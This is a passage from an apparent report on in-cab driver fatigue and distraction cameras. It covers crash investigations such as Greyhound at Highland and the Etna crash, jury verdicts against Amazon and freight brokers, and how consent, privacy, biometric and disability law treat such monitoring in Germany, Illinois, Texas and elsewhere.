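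The American Transportation Research Institute reports that only 40 percent of the lawyers and 39 percent of the insurers thought drivers should have access to the footage. Both groups, like drivers, wanted to limit access mainly to safety managers. This limit protects drivers' privacy from curious colleagues, but a driver who can't get the clip will find it hard to challenge a manager's account of it.

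Insurers rated driver-facing cameras 7.9 out of 10 for improving safety, and most said that policyholders who installed them had improved safety by 10 to 45 percent. Yet only 21 percent of insurers offered a lower premium, with discounts of 1 to 10 percent. An insurer confident of a 45 percent improvement could afford a much bigger discount. No insurer required driver-facing cameras, while 35 percent required road-facing ones.

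### The Greyhound crash

The most detailed public account of a company that had warnings and did little with them comes from a bus crash. At 1:48 a.m. on July 12, 2023, a Greyhound bus travelling from Indianapolis to St. Louis left Interstate 70 near Highland, Illinois, and entered the exit ramp of a rest area where it was not due to stop. At about 60 miles an hour, it hit three trucks parked on the shoulder of the ramp. Three passengers died, and the driver and 11 other passengers were injured. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the driver was fatigued.

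NTSB's *Collision of Motorcoach with Combination Vehicles Parked Along Exit Ramp* (2025) describes a Greyhound bus with a Lytx DriveCam system, which had one camera facing the driver and one facing the road. The system could detect speeding, close following, missed stops, phone use and unfastened seat belts, sound an alert, and send Greyhound a 20-second clip. Greyhound told investigators that it could also detect signs of fatigue such as weaving, but the company had no policy for collecting or analysing that information. Passengers said the driver had been drifting out of the lane and over the rumble strips throughout the trip. Investigators found no evidence that the system had captured any of this, but the crash had damaged the unit too badly for anyone to recover its data.

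In the year before the crash, the system recorded 71 events for this driver, including 25 for following too closely, 20 for failing to stop fully, 13 for speeding and 4 for an obstructed lens. In May 2023 the driver was among the 20 worst-scoring of Greyhound's 1,054 drivers. Greyhound could not show that anyone had disciplined the driver for any of these events. It said it had lost paper records when terminals moved in February 2021, but that move cannot explain missing records from 2022 and 2023.

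Lockridge's (2025) conclusion in *Driver Monitoring Tech Won’t Prevent Crashes Without Fleet Oversight* that Greyhound "had the tools to see this crash coming" is only partly true. The company could see that the driver sped and tailgated, but the NTSB found nothing fatigue-related among the 71 events. The closest was a single lane departure.

The driver was tired largely because of the roster. Between June 21 and June 25, the driver started work at about 3 a.m., 4:30 p.m., 10:30 a.m., 9 a.m. and 11 a.m., and again at about 10 p.m. on the last day. By the time of the crash, the driver had been awake for about 17 hours and on duty for about 13, and was within the legal driving limits. Greyhound had offered a hotel room for a four-and-a-half-hour layover that evening, but the driver apparently did not use it. The NTSB counted this as a contributing factor, but accepted that it was hard to sleep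 in the early evening.

Illinois law prohibited the three trucks from parking on the ramp, but truck drivers regularly parked there because the rest area had too few spaces, a shortage that no camera in the bus could have fixed. The NTSB listed the parked trucks as a contributing cause because they left the bus less room to stop or return to the road, and it urged the US transport department to provide more truck parking.

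In 1998 another Greyhound driver working irregular shifts ran into parked trucks beside the Pennsylvania Turnpike, and seven people died. The NTSB asked Greyhound to make its schedules more regular and in 2008 accepted that it had done so. The Highland driver's shifts were even more irregular than the 1998 driver's.

The NTSB now wants Greyhound to revise its schedules again. It also wants the company to discipline drivers for events caught on camera, up to dismissal. Some safety specialists fear this will discourage drivers from reporting tiredness. The case for new schedules is stronger. Punishing the driver for tailgating might have reduced the tailgating, but it is unclear how it would have prevented the fatigue. If Greyhound had dismissed this driver, a replacement would have worked the same shifts. As evidence that cameras and coaching work, the NTSB cites Hickman's uncontrolled study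 and the model that Lytx commissioned.

The NTSB does not decide who pays, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. But injured passengers can demand the same camera records from the company.

### Amazon and the drivers it does not employ

Stored events have cost companies far more money in court than they have cost drivers. In December 2023 a South Carolina jury awarded $44.63 million to Shannon Shaw, a motorcyclist injured in a collision with an Amazon delivery van. South Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *Jury returns eight-figure damage award in crash* (2024) reports that software Amazon required had recorded more than 90 instances of distracted driving by the van's driver in five months and reported them to Amazon. If the driver worked five days a week, that is more than 80 per 100 routes. In 2021, the year of the crash, contractors needed fewer than 5 per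 100 routes to get Amazon's top rating, although the software in this case may have counted differently.

The jury found Amazon grossly negligent in hiring, supervising and retaining the driver. It awarded $14.41 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $30 million against Amazon, $175,000 against the driver and $50,000 against the contractor that employed the driver. For a driver earning $40,000 a year, $175,000 is more than four years' gross pay. The amounts eventually paid may differ from the verdict, since companies often appeal and judges can reduce punitive damages.

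A specialist also examined the driver's phone and found data use consistent with watching high-resolution video at the time of the crash. This evidence makes the verdict more convincing than one based on alerts alone, because cameras often get distraction wrong.

Monitoring also helped Shaw's lawyers with an earlier question, whether Amazon was liable for the driver's actions. Vicarious liability normally covers employees, and Amazon argued that the driver and the contractor were independent of it. The lawyers replied that Amazon controlled the work because it designed the routes, assigned the packages and constantly monitored the driving, and the jury agreed.

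In a 2024 case, a Georgia jury awarded $16.2 million after a delivery driver hit a child on a bicycle. Courtroom View Network's *Bradfield et al v. Amazon Logistics et al* (2024) reports that the jury assigned 85 percent of the fault to Amazon for negligent training, 10 percent to the driver and 5 percent to a neighbour. Amazon's share is $13.8 million. The jurors also found that Amazon controlled the contractor closely enough to be liable for the driver's conduct, so it could also owe the driver's $1.6 million share. The ABA Journal reports that Lytton, a commentator, expects more courts to treat contract drivers as employees.

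Another case is more directly relevant to fatigue alerts. A van driver working for an Amazon contractor allegedly fell asleep in 2024 and hit Malcolm Carnwath's car head-on. In July 2026 a Massachusetts jury awarded Carnwath $56 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Jury Awards 78-Year Old Victim $56 Million for Crash* (2026). Carnwath's lawyers say dashboard footage showed the driver's eyes closing repeatedly just before the crash (Breakstone, White & Gluck's *Breakstone & Merrigan Secure $56 Million Verdict Against Amazon for Malcolm Carnwath*).

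The van cameras Amazon uses can also warn a drowsy driver. Sweeney Merrigan's *Amazon Delivery Accident Lawsuit*, from another of Carnwath's law firms, describes a dispute over whether the jury should hear about those warnings. Amazon said they were irrelevant to its liability, while Carnwath's lawyers said they showed how much control Amazon had over the driver. The published accounts do not establish whether an alert sounded in the van or anyone received one.

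Amazon denied liability until a week before the trial, when it accepted it "in order to simplify the trial". Siegel (2026), in *$56M Amazon Crash Verdict Beats $20M Settlement Offer*, reports that the trial then lasted two days. The jurors only had to decide how much Carnwath should get, not what Amazon knew or controlled. Carnwath's lawyers call the concession a precedent. It does not bind other courts, and Amazon limited it to this case, but other injured people can point to it.

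Other companies that rely on contractors face the same argument. In September 2026 an arbitrator rejected Uber's claim to be only a technology platform and held it vicariously liable for a driver's negligence in a fatal accident. The victim's parents were to receive $40 million (Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver’s negligence* (2026)). New Jersey's lawsuit against Amazon also concerns the company's power over drivers it calls independent, though it isn't about crashes (Claims Journal's *New Jersey Sues Amazon Alleging Poor Pay And Conditions for Drivers* (2026)).

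A company that monitors its contractors' drivers closely may prevent some crashes, but under these rulings it also creates evidence that it controls them. Amazon has promised to take only collision data from the outside trucking companies that haul its freight. This protects drivers' privacy, and it also means there is less evidence that Amazon controls them and fewer warnings that a court could say it ignored.

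### Suing the broker

Freight brokers are further from the driver than Amazon is. A broker matches a company that has goods to move with a trucking company that will carry them, and keeps the difference between what the first pays and what the second charges. About 28,000 brokers arrange roughly a third of US freight. Until May 2026, federal courts disagreed about whether people hurt in a crash could sue the broker for choosing an unsafe trucking company.

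In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that federal law does not stop injured people from suing a freight broker for negligently hiring a carrier. Shawn Montgomery lost a leg in Illinois when a truck veered off course and hit his stationary tractor-trailer. He sued C.H. Robinson, the broker that had hired the carrier, arguing that the carrier's "conditional" federal safety rating should have alerted the broker to the danger. Federal law stops states from regulating trucking prices, routes and services but leaves them their authority over safety, and the justices reasoned that negligent-hiring claims fall under safety. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), most states allow lawsuits over the careless choice of a contractor.

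The ruling allows the claim against C.H. Robinson to proceed but does not decide whether the company was careless. In a separate opinion, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that brokers who act reasonably and use reputable carriers should be able to defend themselves. He also accepted that brokers will pay for lawsuits and insurance even when they win, and that consumers will bear part of that cost through higher prices.

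Two months later, a Texas jury returned a $604 million verdict over a 2021 pile-up in Mississippi that killed three people. *$604 Million Verdict Tests Broker Liability After Supreme Court Ruling* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the jury found the driver, the carrier and the broker, C.H. Robinson, negligent, and assigned the broker the largest share of fault. The verdict is not final. C.H. Robinson plans to appeal and says the carrier had a satisfactory safety rating. The victims' lawyers say that regulators had flagged the carrier for unsafe driving, and that the driver had told both the carrier and the broker he was too sick to continue.

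If the lawyers are right, the driver warned C.H. Robinson without any sensor. A fatigue event that reached a broker would be the same sort of warning, in writing. A broker that asked carriers for their rates of fatigue events could choose safer carriers, but it would also have a record showing that it knew which were worst.

Insurance helps explain why injured people sue brokers and retailers as well as truckers. Federal law requires an interstate carrier of ordinary freight to have only $750,000 of liability insurance, which would cover little more than 1 percent of Carnwath's award. Federal law doesn't require brokers to insure against crashes, but the largest can pay much more.

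### Australia's chain of responsibility

Australia's Heavy Vehicle National Law assigns responsibility before anyone is hurt, whereas US courts usually sort it out afterward. The law's "chain of responsibility" includes the driver's employer, the truck's operator, whoever schedules the trip, the companies that send and receive the goods, and those who pack, load and unload them. Since October 2018, each of them has had a duty to make the transport safe so far as is reasonably practicable. Executives must check that their company complies. The law also bans requests and contracts that would cause a driver to speed or drive while fatigued.

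A regulator can therefore prosecute a customer that insists on an impossible arrival time, even if the driver arrives unharmed. If the Highland crash had happened under this law, the people who set the bus driver's shifts would have had a legal duty. A stored alert would strengthen the case against them, because once a monitoring centre has phoned a scheduler about a driver falling asleep, the scheduler can hardly argue that stopping the trip was not practicable.

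The law covers only vehicles over 4.5 tonnes, so most delivery vans fall outside it, and Western Australia and the Northern Territory have not adopted it. A prosecution punishes the company but does not compensate the victim. Investigators also have to ask for the rosters and delivery contracts, whereas the clip of the driver is already on file. The duty therefore helps tired drivers only if investigators examine the companies in the chain as well as the driver.

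### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, a human operator who had limited control over it can take the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

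A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits the idea that monitoring can move blame onto workers. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. Video from a driver-facing camera showed that the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB blamed Vasquez's inattention, but it also found that Uber rarely reviewed footage of its operators, though it could have, and had cut the crew from two people to one.

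The idea fits fatigue cameras in trucks and buses less well. A truck driver controls the vehicle and the camera only gives warnings, so a driver who ignores them deserves some of the blame. The failures at Highland involved shifts, supervision and parking. The NTSB named the driver's fatigue as the probable cause, but it also named Greyhound and the shortage of truck parking.

In the lawsuits, however, companies bore most of the cost. Amazon's share of the punitive damages in Shaw's case was more than 99 percent. In the others, juries and an arbitrator also put most of the cost on the company with the most money. These cases give companies little reason to expect that monitoring will shift legal liability to their drivers.

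Within companies, however, drivers still tend to get the blame. Greyhound had written records of 13 violations by the Highland driver, many of them first detected by the camera, but it seems to have kept no similar records on the people who scheduled the shifts. Amazon's contractors withheld bonuses over camera events, and the Washington Examiner's *Amazon’s AI cameras in delivery vehicles have some drivers crying foul* describes appeals that were open to contractors, not drivers.

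The dispatcher is another possible crumple zone. When the monitoring centre calls at three in the morning, the dispatcher has to choose between delaying a delivery and keeping a tired driver on the road, and may not have the authority to send a replacement. If the driver crashes, the call log will record the dispatcher's decision but not the staffing budget that limited it.

### Which way liability moves

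After a serious crash, monitoring tends to shift legal liability from the driver to the companies that knew about the danger or controlled the work, but usually only if an outsider is badly hurt. An injured motorist can sue, demand the company's records and look for whoever can afford to pay. Without such a lawsuit, the employer usually decides how to interpret the video and what happens to the driver.

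Who bears the blame also depends on what the company did after the alert. If it took a tired driver off the road and changed the shift, it can use the log in its defence. Otherwise, the log would count against it. Courts could weaken the incentive to act by treating a company that never looked at its alerts more leniently than one that looked and did too little. The "should have known" test is meant to prevent that, but it is harder to apply to a company that chose not to collect the data.

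The records help drivers least when they are the only people hurt. Suppose the Highland driver had been alone on the bus and hit an empty embankment. Workers' compensation would normally have paid the driver without an inquiry into the shifts, and the NTSB would probably not have investigated. Greyhound would still have had 71 events on file against the driver, but the driver would have had no lawsuit in which to demand the rosters.

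## Can a worker refuse, and what does the law require?

Suppose a carrier fits the same fatigue camera to its trucks in Illinois, Texas and Germany. The system works like Guardian, with a vibrating seat, remote reviewers and calls to a manager. Before the first trip, the carrier asks each driver to sign a consent form, and drivers who refuse can expect to lose their jobs.

### What a signature is worth

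People consent freely only if they can refuse without serious harm, and a driver who needs the job to pay rent cannot. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, takes this view in its 2020 guidelines on consent. It considers employees' consent unlikely to be free and tells employers to rely on another legal basis for most of the staff data they process. As an example of valid consent, it describes a film crew that wants to shoot in part of an office, where anyone who objects can work at another desk that day.

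The law already prevents workers from agreeing to some terms. The 11-hour limit on driving applies even to a trucker who would gladly waive it. Rejecting consent as a justification for cameras therefore doesn't mean voiding every contract that includes night shifts, low pay or drug tests, which people also accept because they need the work. If a signature can't justify the camera, the employer has to show that the camera is necessary and proportionate, and an outsider can check that. Consent is also a poor basis for a safety system under EU law because a person can withdraw it at any time, so a driver could switch the camera off on the night it was most needed.

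The best argument for mandatory monitoring is the danger to other people. Most of those killed in US crashes involving large trucks are outside the truck, and they had no say in who was driving it or how sleepy the driver was. Truckers already accept drug tests, medical examinations and driving logs for this reason, and a driver who finds the camera intolerable can look for other work.

This argument justifies less monitoring than carriers usually install. It depends on the device making other people safer, which no controlled crash study has yet shown. It also applies differently to each camera function. The seat can vibrate without anyone storing a record. A call to a dispatcher can end the trip, which also protects other road users. Filming a driver asleep in the bunk protects nobody, and keeping clips for a year protects other road users only if managers use the clips to improve driving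 or schedules.

The case for requiring a sensor is weaker when only the worker is at risk, as with a posture sensor on a warehouse picker or a heat sensor on a roofer. Employers require helmets, which mainly protect the wearer, so the worker's own safety can sometimes justify a rule. But a heart-rate sensor, unlike a helmet, might reveal an illness or a pregnancy to the employer. The employer also controls much of the hazard and could provide shade, water and shorter shifts. A fair compromise would be to make the sensor optional and have it warn only the wearer.

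That compromise has two problems. Heat strain impairs judgement, so a worker may ignore a private warning when it matters most. This is a good reason to alert a colleague or a medic, but not to keep a year of pulse readings. Workers may also feel pressured to wear a sensor that is officially voluntary. If 18 of 20 roofers wear it, the foreman will wonder what the other two are hiding, unless someone outside the line of management hands out the devices.

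Most dangerous jobs put more than one person at risk. A crane operator who faints can kill someone below, so the case for monitoring crane operators is similar to the case for monitoring truck drivers.

### The same camera under three laws

| | Germany | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a signed form settle the matter? | Usually not | It is essential, and the employer can make it a condition of the job | The carrier needs consent if the camera captures face geometry, but not in writing |
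| What else must the carrier do? | Find another legal basis, assess the privacy risks, and get the works council's agreement if there is one | Publish a retention policy and give written notice | Tell drivers beforehand and delete the data on time |
| Who can take action? | The driver, the privacy regulator and the works council | The driver | Only the state attorney general |
| Maximum penalty under the privacy law | €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1,000 per driver for negligence, $5,000 for recklessness | $25,000 per violation |

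### Germany: justify the camera

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the monitoring in the German trucks. Its main requirements for workplace monitoring are a lawful basis, a defined purpose, no more data than necessary, and safeguards for the people concerned (Marciniak, 2026, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*). The carrier would probably rely on its legitimate interest in road safety as its lawful basis. It could also cite Germany's own rules on employee data, but a 2023 ruling by the EU's top court on a nearly identical state law cast doubt on them.

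A legitimate interest has to outweigh the driver's interest in privacy, and regulators have been sceptical. In a 2017 opinion on data processing at work, the Board's predecessor considered a transport company that used in-cab cameras to improve its drivers' skills. Although the cameras kept footage only after events such as sudden braking, the regulators concluded that the drivers' rights prevailed, partly because the company could have used less intrusive measures such as automatic braking. The opinion isn't binding, and detecting fatigue is a more urgent purpose than improving skills. But a German carrier can still expect to be asked about less intrusive alternatives.

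EU vehicle law makes that question harder to answer. Since July 2024 every new truck sold in the EU has needed a drowsiness and attention warning, and since July 2026 a distraction warning as well. The law requires these systems to work as a closed loop, and they may not keep data longer than they need it or make it available to third parties. A carrier whose new trucks already warn a drowsy driver therefore has to explain why it also needs a camera that sends clips to a manager. Its best answer is that a manager, unlike a built-in warning, can stop the trip. The carrier has a stronger case for trucks too old to have the built-in warning.

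The GDPR sets stricter conditions for health data and for biometric data used to identify someone. A camera that measures eyelids without recognising the driver falls outside the biometric category. It is less clear whether a fatigue event counts as health data. One drowsy night reveals little about a driver's health, but thirty events in a month might point to sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. The EU's top court has read "health data" broadly in other cases, so a cautious carrier would meet the stricter conditions, for instance by showing that it needs the data to fulfil its legal duty to protect workers. A carrier using heart-rate watches would almost certainly have to meet them.

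The carrier must also tell drivers what it collects and assess the privacy risks before it starts. If the vendor's reviewers work in Australia and the United States, as Guardian's do, the carrier needs a legal mechanism for sending clips there, usually a standard contract approved by the European Commission. If the drivers have elected a works council, German law gives it a say over any technical device that can monitor behaviour or performance. The carrier cannot switch the camera on until the council agrees or a conciliation board decides the dispute.

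A driver cannot simply refuse a camera that passes all these tests. The driver can object on personal grounds, and the carrier then needs compelling reasons to continue. The driver can also demand a copy of the clips, complain to the regulator or sue for damages.

### Is fatigue an emotion?

The EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover cameras that detect fatigue from a driver's face, because the Act's preamble distinguishes emotions, such as happiness, anger and shame, from physical states, such as pain and fatigue. It gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The carrier therefore doesn't need the safety exception for its fatigue alerts.

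The carrier might need the exception if it switched on features that label a driver angry or stressed from facial expressions, because these infer emotions. It could argue that angry drivers crash more, but the European Commission interprets the exception narrowly in its guidelines and rejects general stress monitoring at work. A stress score in a driver's weekly report would probably break the law, and the fine can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

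The Act also classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk. Employers using such systems will have to appoint competent people to oversee them, keep their logs for at least six months, and inform workers and their representatives before using them. A fatigue camera very likely evaluates drivers if the carrier turns the fatigue events it records into a driver score, but arguably does not if it only vibrates the seat.

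These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. As of December 2026, the German driver therefore has the protection of the GDPR and the works council, but not yet of the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

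Some delivery workers get other protections from the EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who work through digital labour platforms. It requires human oversight of automated monitoring and bars platforms from processing data on a worker's emotional or psychological state. Member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. An ordinary trucking company is not a platform, so its employees cannot rely on the directive.

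### Illinois: get it in writing

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, covers retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It does not cover pulse or skin temperature, so heat sensors usually fall outside it. According to Land Line's *Judge won’t toss truckers’ lawsuit over driver-facing cameras* (2025), a company that collects the covered data must have a written policy on how long it keeps the data and how it destroys them. It must also tell each person in writing what it collects, why and for how long, and get their written consent.

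The Illinois Act accepts a release that an employee signs as a condition of employment, a kind of agreement that European regulators distrust. The driver learns what the camera does and can sue if the carrier skips the required paperwork, but the Act gives the driver no right to refuse the camera and keep the job.

Much of the litigation is about whether fatigue and distraction cameras collect biometric data. Drivers at HMD Trucking, an Illinois carrier, claim they never received written notice or gave written consent. The company argued that the drivers had to show it used the scans to identify them. Judge Manish Shah rejected that argument in 2025, holding that the data need only be capable of identifying someone. The same eyelid measurements can therefore count as biometric in Illinois but fall outside the GDPR's special rules, which cover biometric data only when its purpose is to identify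 someone.

HMD also argued that federal law barred the claim, citing the statute at issue in Montgomery's case against C.H. Robinson. Shah found too little evidence of a significant effect on trucking prices, routes or services, and noted that the Illinois act does not require companies to remove cameras. He was ruling on a request to dismiss the case early, so HMD could raise the defence again with more evidence.

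Camera vendors face similar suits. Lytx says its cameras detect behaviour and collect no biometric data, but it and the carrier Maverick Transportation paid $4.25 million to settle a drivers' case. According to FreightWaves' *Each driver’s payout in Lytx Illinois biometrics case*, lawyers took about a third, 2,061 Illinois drivers were due roughly $631 each, and 1,538 drivers from other states were due $845 each. The payments were this large because few drivers claimed. The companies estimated that up to 85,000 drivers could have been eligible, and if all of them had claimed, each would have received about $31.

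The settlement left the legal question open. Two Ryder drivers also agreed to settle over in-cab cameras (Bloomberg Government, *Ryder Drivers Agree to Settle Truck Camera Biometric Data Suit*, 2025), and other drivers can still bring the same claims. A lawsuit alleges that Samsara, a vendor, collected truckers' face geometry without written consent (*Lawsuit Claims Samsara Collects Truck Drivers’ Biometric Info Without Proper Disclosures, Consent*). Since drivers sue vendors as well as employers, the Illinois carrier's form should name the vendor and cover the transfer of data to it.

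#### What the 2024 change did to damages

In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court decided that each unlawful scan of a person counted as a separate violation. If a fleet of 300 drivers, about the size of HMD's, used cameras that scanned each driver's face once a shift for 250 shifts a year, a year of negligent violations would cost up to $75 million, at $1,000 a scan.

In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method, which lowers the fleet's maximum to $300,000 for negligence or $1.5 million for recklessness. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that in April 2026 a federal appeals court applied this limit to cases already under way when the law changed. The court also stressed that judges can award less than these maximums. Levenfeld Pearlstein, another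 law firm, cautions that the Illinois Supreme Court has the final word on state law and could disagree.

Large fleets still have reason to worry. In 2022 a jury found that the railway BNSF had violated the rights of 45,600 truck drivers who scanned their fingerprints at its yards, and the damages came to $228 million, or $5,000 per driver. The judge later set the award aside, and the parties settled for about $1,000 per driver, according to FreightWaves. Thousands of truckers may be able to join a similar case against Union Pacific. The railway tried to stop that case by invoking the act's exemption for government contractors, but failed (Bilyk, 2026, *State contractor exemption doesn’t shield UP from truckers’ IL fingerprint scan suit*).

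A company that never receives the data has a better defence. A federal judge dismissed a car owner's claim over Hyundai's driver-monitoring camera because she had not plausibly alleged that Hyundai obtained the readings. An appeals court heard the case in February 2026, and the judges questioned her lawyer sharply. In August the same court upheld Samsung's win against phone and tablet users, who had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data. This reasoning favours systems that process all their data inside the vehicle. It helps the carrier less because the carrier's camera sends clips out of the truck, although the vendor might argue that the face measurements never leave it.

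Illinois also regulates what the carrier does with the results. Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes a change to the state's Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, that bans discriminatory uses of AI and requires employers to tell staff when they use AI in decisions about discipline, promotion or dismissal. If the carrier uses software to pick out drivers for a warning letter, the carrier needs to give them this notice separately from the biometric one.

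### Texas: one enforcer

Texas also has a biometric law, which covers almost the same list of identifiers. A company that captures them for a commercial purpose must first inform the person and get consent, though not necessarily in writing. It must destroy the data within a year of no longer needing them. Only the attorney general can sue, so a driver who never saw a form can complain to the state but cannot claim damages under this law.

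The Texas penalty of up to $25,000 per violation is still a serious threat. One violation for each of 300 drivers could cost $7.5 million, five times the Illinois maximum for the same fleet. Texas has used the law against much larger companies, including Meta, which agreed to pay $1.4 billion over face recognition in 2024. A trucking company may think such a case is unlikely, but it can remove the risk by using its Illinois form in Texas.

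Texas's broader AI law, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits AI systems designed with intent to discriminate. Showing that a system works worse for one group is not enough to prove a violation. A driver who gets more false alarms because of their eye shape would have a stronger basis for a claim in Illinois. In both states an employer can generally dismiss a worker who refuses the camera, unless a contract, a union agreement or a discrimination law says otherwise.

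### When the truck crosses a state line

The carrier's drivers will cross state lines. Scirica (2026) warns in *Fleets, cameras, and AI* that state wiretap, biometric and notice laws differ enough to expose carriers to major legal risk, and recommends that carriers tailor their policies to each jurisdiction.

Sound is the easiest problem to avoid, because a fatigue camera doesn't need a microphone and the carrier can switch the microphone off. Federal and Texas law allow recording a conversation if one participant consents. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, and Illinois requires it to record a private conversation secretly. If a cab microphone picks up a driver's phone call with a spouse, the driver's signature may cover the driver's half, but the spouse hasn't signed anything.

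Notice laws vary in what they cover. New York requires employers to give written notice before monitoring phone, email or internet use, which may not cover a camera aimed at a driver. New Jersey requires written notice before an employer uses a tracking device in a vehicle an employee drives. A carrier that explains the camera, the GPS and the logging device in one document before the driver's first trip would satisfy most of these rules.

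California goes further. Its vehicle code limits event recorders to saving the 30 seconds before and after a triggering event, and entitles employed drivers to free, unedited copies of the recordings within five days of asking. Most of the lawyers and insurers in the American Transportation Research Institute's survey would have denied drivers this access.

From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations will also restrict decisions about pay, work assignments, discipline and dismissal when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. Employers covered by the state's privacy act will have to give workers notice beforehand and, in many cases, let them opt out or appeal to a person. The rules apply to a bonus that is withdrawn automatically when a worker's safety score falls too low, but not to a decision by a manager who watches the clip, understands what the software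 can get wrong and has the authority to overrule it. The legislature passed a wider bill on automated management in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October.

### When a sensor becomes a medical examination

The Americans with Disabilities Act applies in both Illinois and Texas, and it protects all employees, including those without a disability. It lets employers require a medical examination only in limited circumstances. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the act at work, warns in *Using Wearable Technologies Under Federal Employment Discrimination Laws* (2024) that devices collecting information about a person's physical or mental condition, such as blood pressure monitors and eye trackers, may be conducting such an examination.

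If the fatigue camera is a medical examination, the carrier must show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, unless an exception applies. The exceptions cover examinations that federal safety rules require, certain public-safety jobs such as firefighting, and voluntary health programmes. No federal rule requires the camera, and a programme that drivers must join to keep their jobs is not voluntary, so the carrier has to rely on business necessity.

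A trucker has already lost a similar argument. Crete Carrier, a Nebraska company, required drivers with a body mass index of 35 or more to take a sleep study, because obesity raises the risk of sleep apnoea. Robert Parker refused, with a note from a medical professional saying the test was unnecessary, and the company stopped giving him work. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled for Crete, reasoning that an employer can test a whole class of workers if it has a reasonable basis for thinking the class poses a safety risk. The ruling doesn't bind the courts that cover Illinois and Texas, but it suggests they might accept a fatigue camera for truckers. A heart-rate watch on every warehouse picker would be harder to defend, because Crete tested only drivers with a known risk factor.

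Even when an examination is lawful, the EEOC says employers must keep the medical data confidential and in separate files, so a fatigue record should not be in a portal that any dispatcher can open. An employer may also have to excuse a worker from wearing a device, or offer an alternative, because of religion, disability or pregnancy. These accommodations are the closest US workers come to a legal right to refuse. Firing someone over a high heart rate caused by a heart condition could break the law, and so could punishing workers based on readings that are less accurate on dark skin.

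The EEOC's fact sheet was online for only about a month. Cooley reports that the agency removed it after President Trump replaced the agency's leadership in early 2025, and that the Labor Department removed its own guidance on AI and workers' rights. The National Labor Relations Board's top lawyer also withdrew a memo on electronic surveillance that February. The guidance had only explained how agencies read existing statutes, which still apply. But in April 2025 Trump told agencies to stop prioritising cases about policies that harm one group without any intent to discriminate, and most claims about inaccurate sensors would be of this kind. Workers can still bring such cases, but usually at their own expense.

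### The crash at Etna

US regulators could settle part of the argument about refusal by making monitoring equipment compulsory. On November 14, 2023, a truck on Interstate 70 near Etna, Ohio, drove into the back of a traffic queue without slowing. The crash killed three students on a chartered coach and three people in a car, and injured more than 40 others. NTSB's *Fatal I-70 Collision in Ohio Prompts Safety Recommendations* (2025) attributes the crash to the driver's inattention, along with poor management of the queue and a lack of warnings to approaching traffic. It adds that the truck had no driver monitoring system, which could have alerted the driver.

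In September 2025 the NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle standards, require driver monitoring on all commercial vehicles rated above 10,000 pounds. That would include many delivery trucks as well as tractor-trailers. It wants the systems to detect inattention and other risky driving, and to immediately warn the driver through more than one sense.

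FreightWaves' *NTSB to Feds* lists three roadside inspections of the Etna driver while he worked for Mid-State Systems. In March 2022 an officer stopped him for driving 75 miles an hour in a 60 zone and saw a video game open on his phone, though he denied playing it at the wheel. Two months later an inspector saw his truck swerving out of its lane. An in-cab alert might have made him look up on the morning of the crash, but his employer could already have known from these inspections that he was a risk.

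The NTSB can only make recommendations, and NHTSA has so far responded with research. National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026) describes a June 10, 2026 notice asking for comments on a planned study. NHTSA wants to build a prototype that combines several sources of data, and test how well it works and whether drivers accept it. According to Truck Driver News, participants would drive a simulator and rate how useful and how annoying the system was. The study may be valuable, but it is several steps away from a rule.

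NHTSA's record suggests a long wait. After the Etna crash, the NTSB repeated a call it had first made about a decade earlier for performance standards for collision-avoidance systems on commercial vehicles. NHTSA also lists as unfinished a 2022 NTSB request for video recorders on trucks and buses over 10,000 pounds. Heavy Duty Trucking has reported plans for a revised proposal on automatic braking for heavy trucks.

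A rule that followed the NTSB's wording would require only an alert. A driver in Illinois or Texas could not refuse it, and the disability law's exception for federal safety requirements would probably cover it. The carrier would still have to justify the rest of its system, including the clips, the call to the dispatcher and the driver score. The rule would not stop the carrier from connecting the required sensor to all three unless NHTSA also copied the EU's closed-loop requirement.

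## How could monitoring be run so that it protects workers?

Even where the law regulates monitoring closely, the employer makes most of the practical decisions, such as who hears about an alert, whether a driver can lose pay over it and which clips to keep. Two fleets with the same cameras can therefore treat their drivers very differently.

### Who should get the alert?

Workers have least to fear from an alert that only they receive. It creates no record, so a driver has little reason to cover the camera. But the driver has to act on it alone, and in the old US test of a drowsiness alarm, drivers often opened a window and kept driving.

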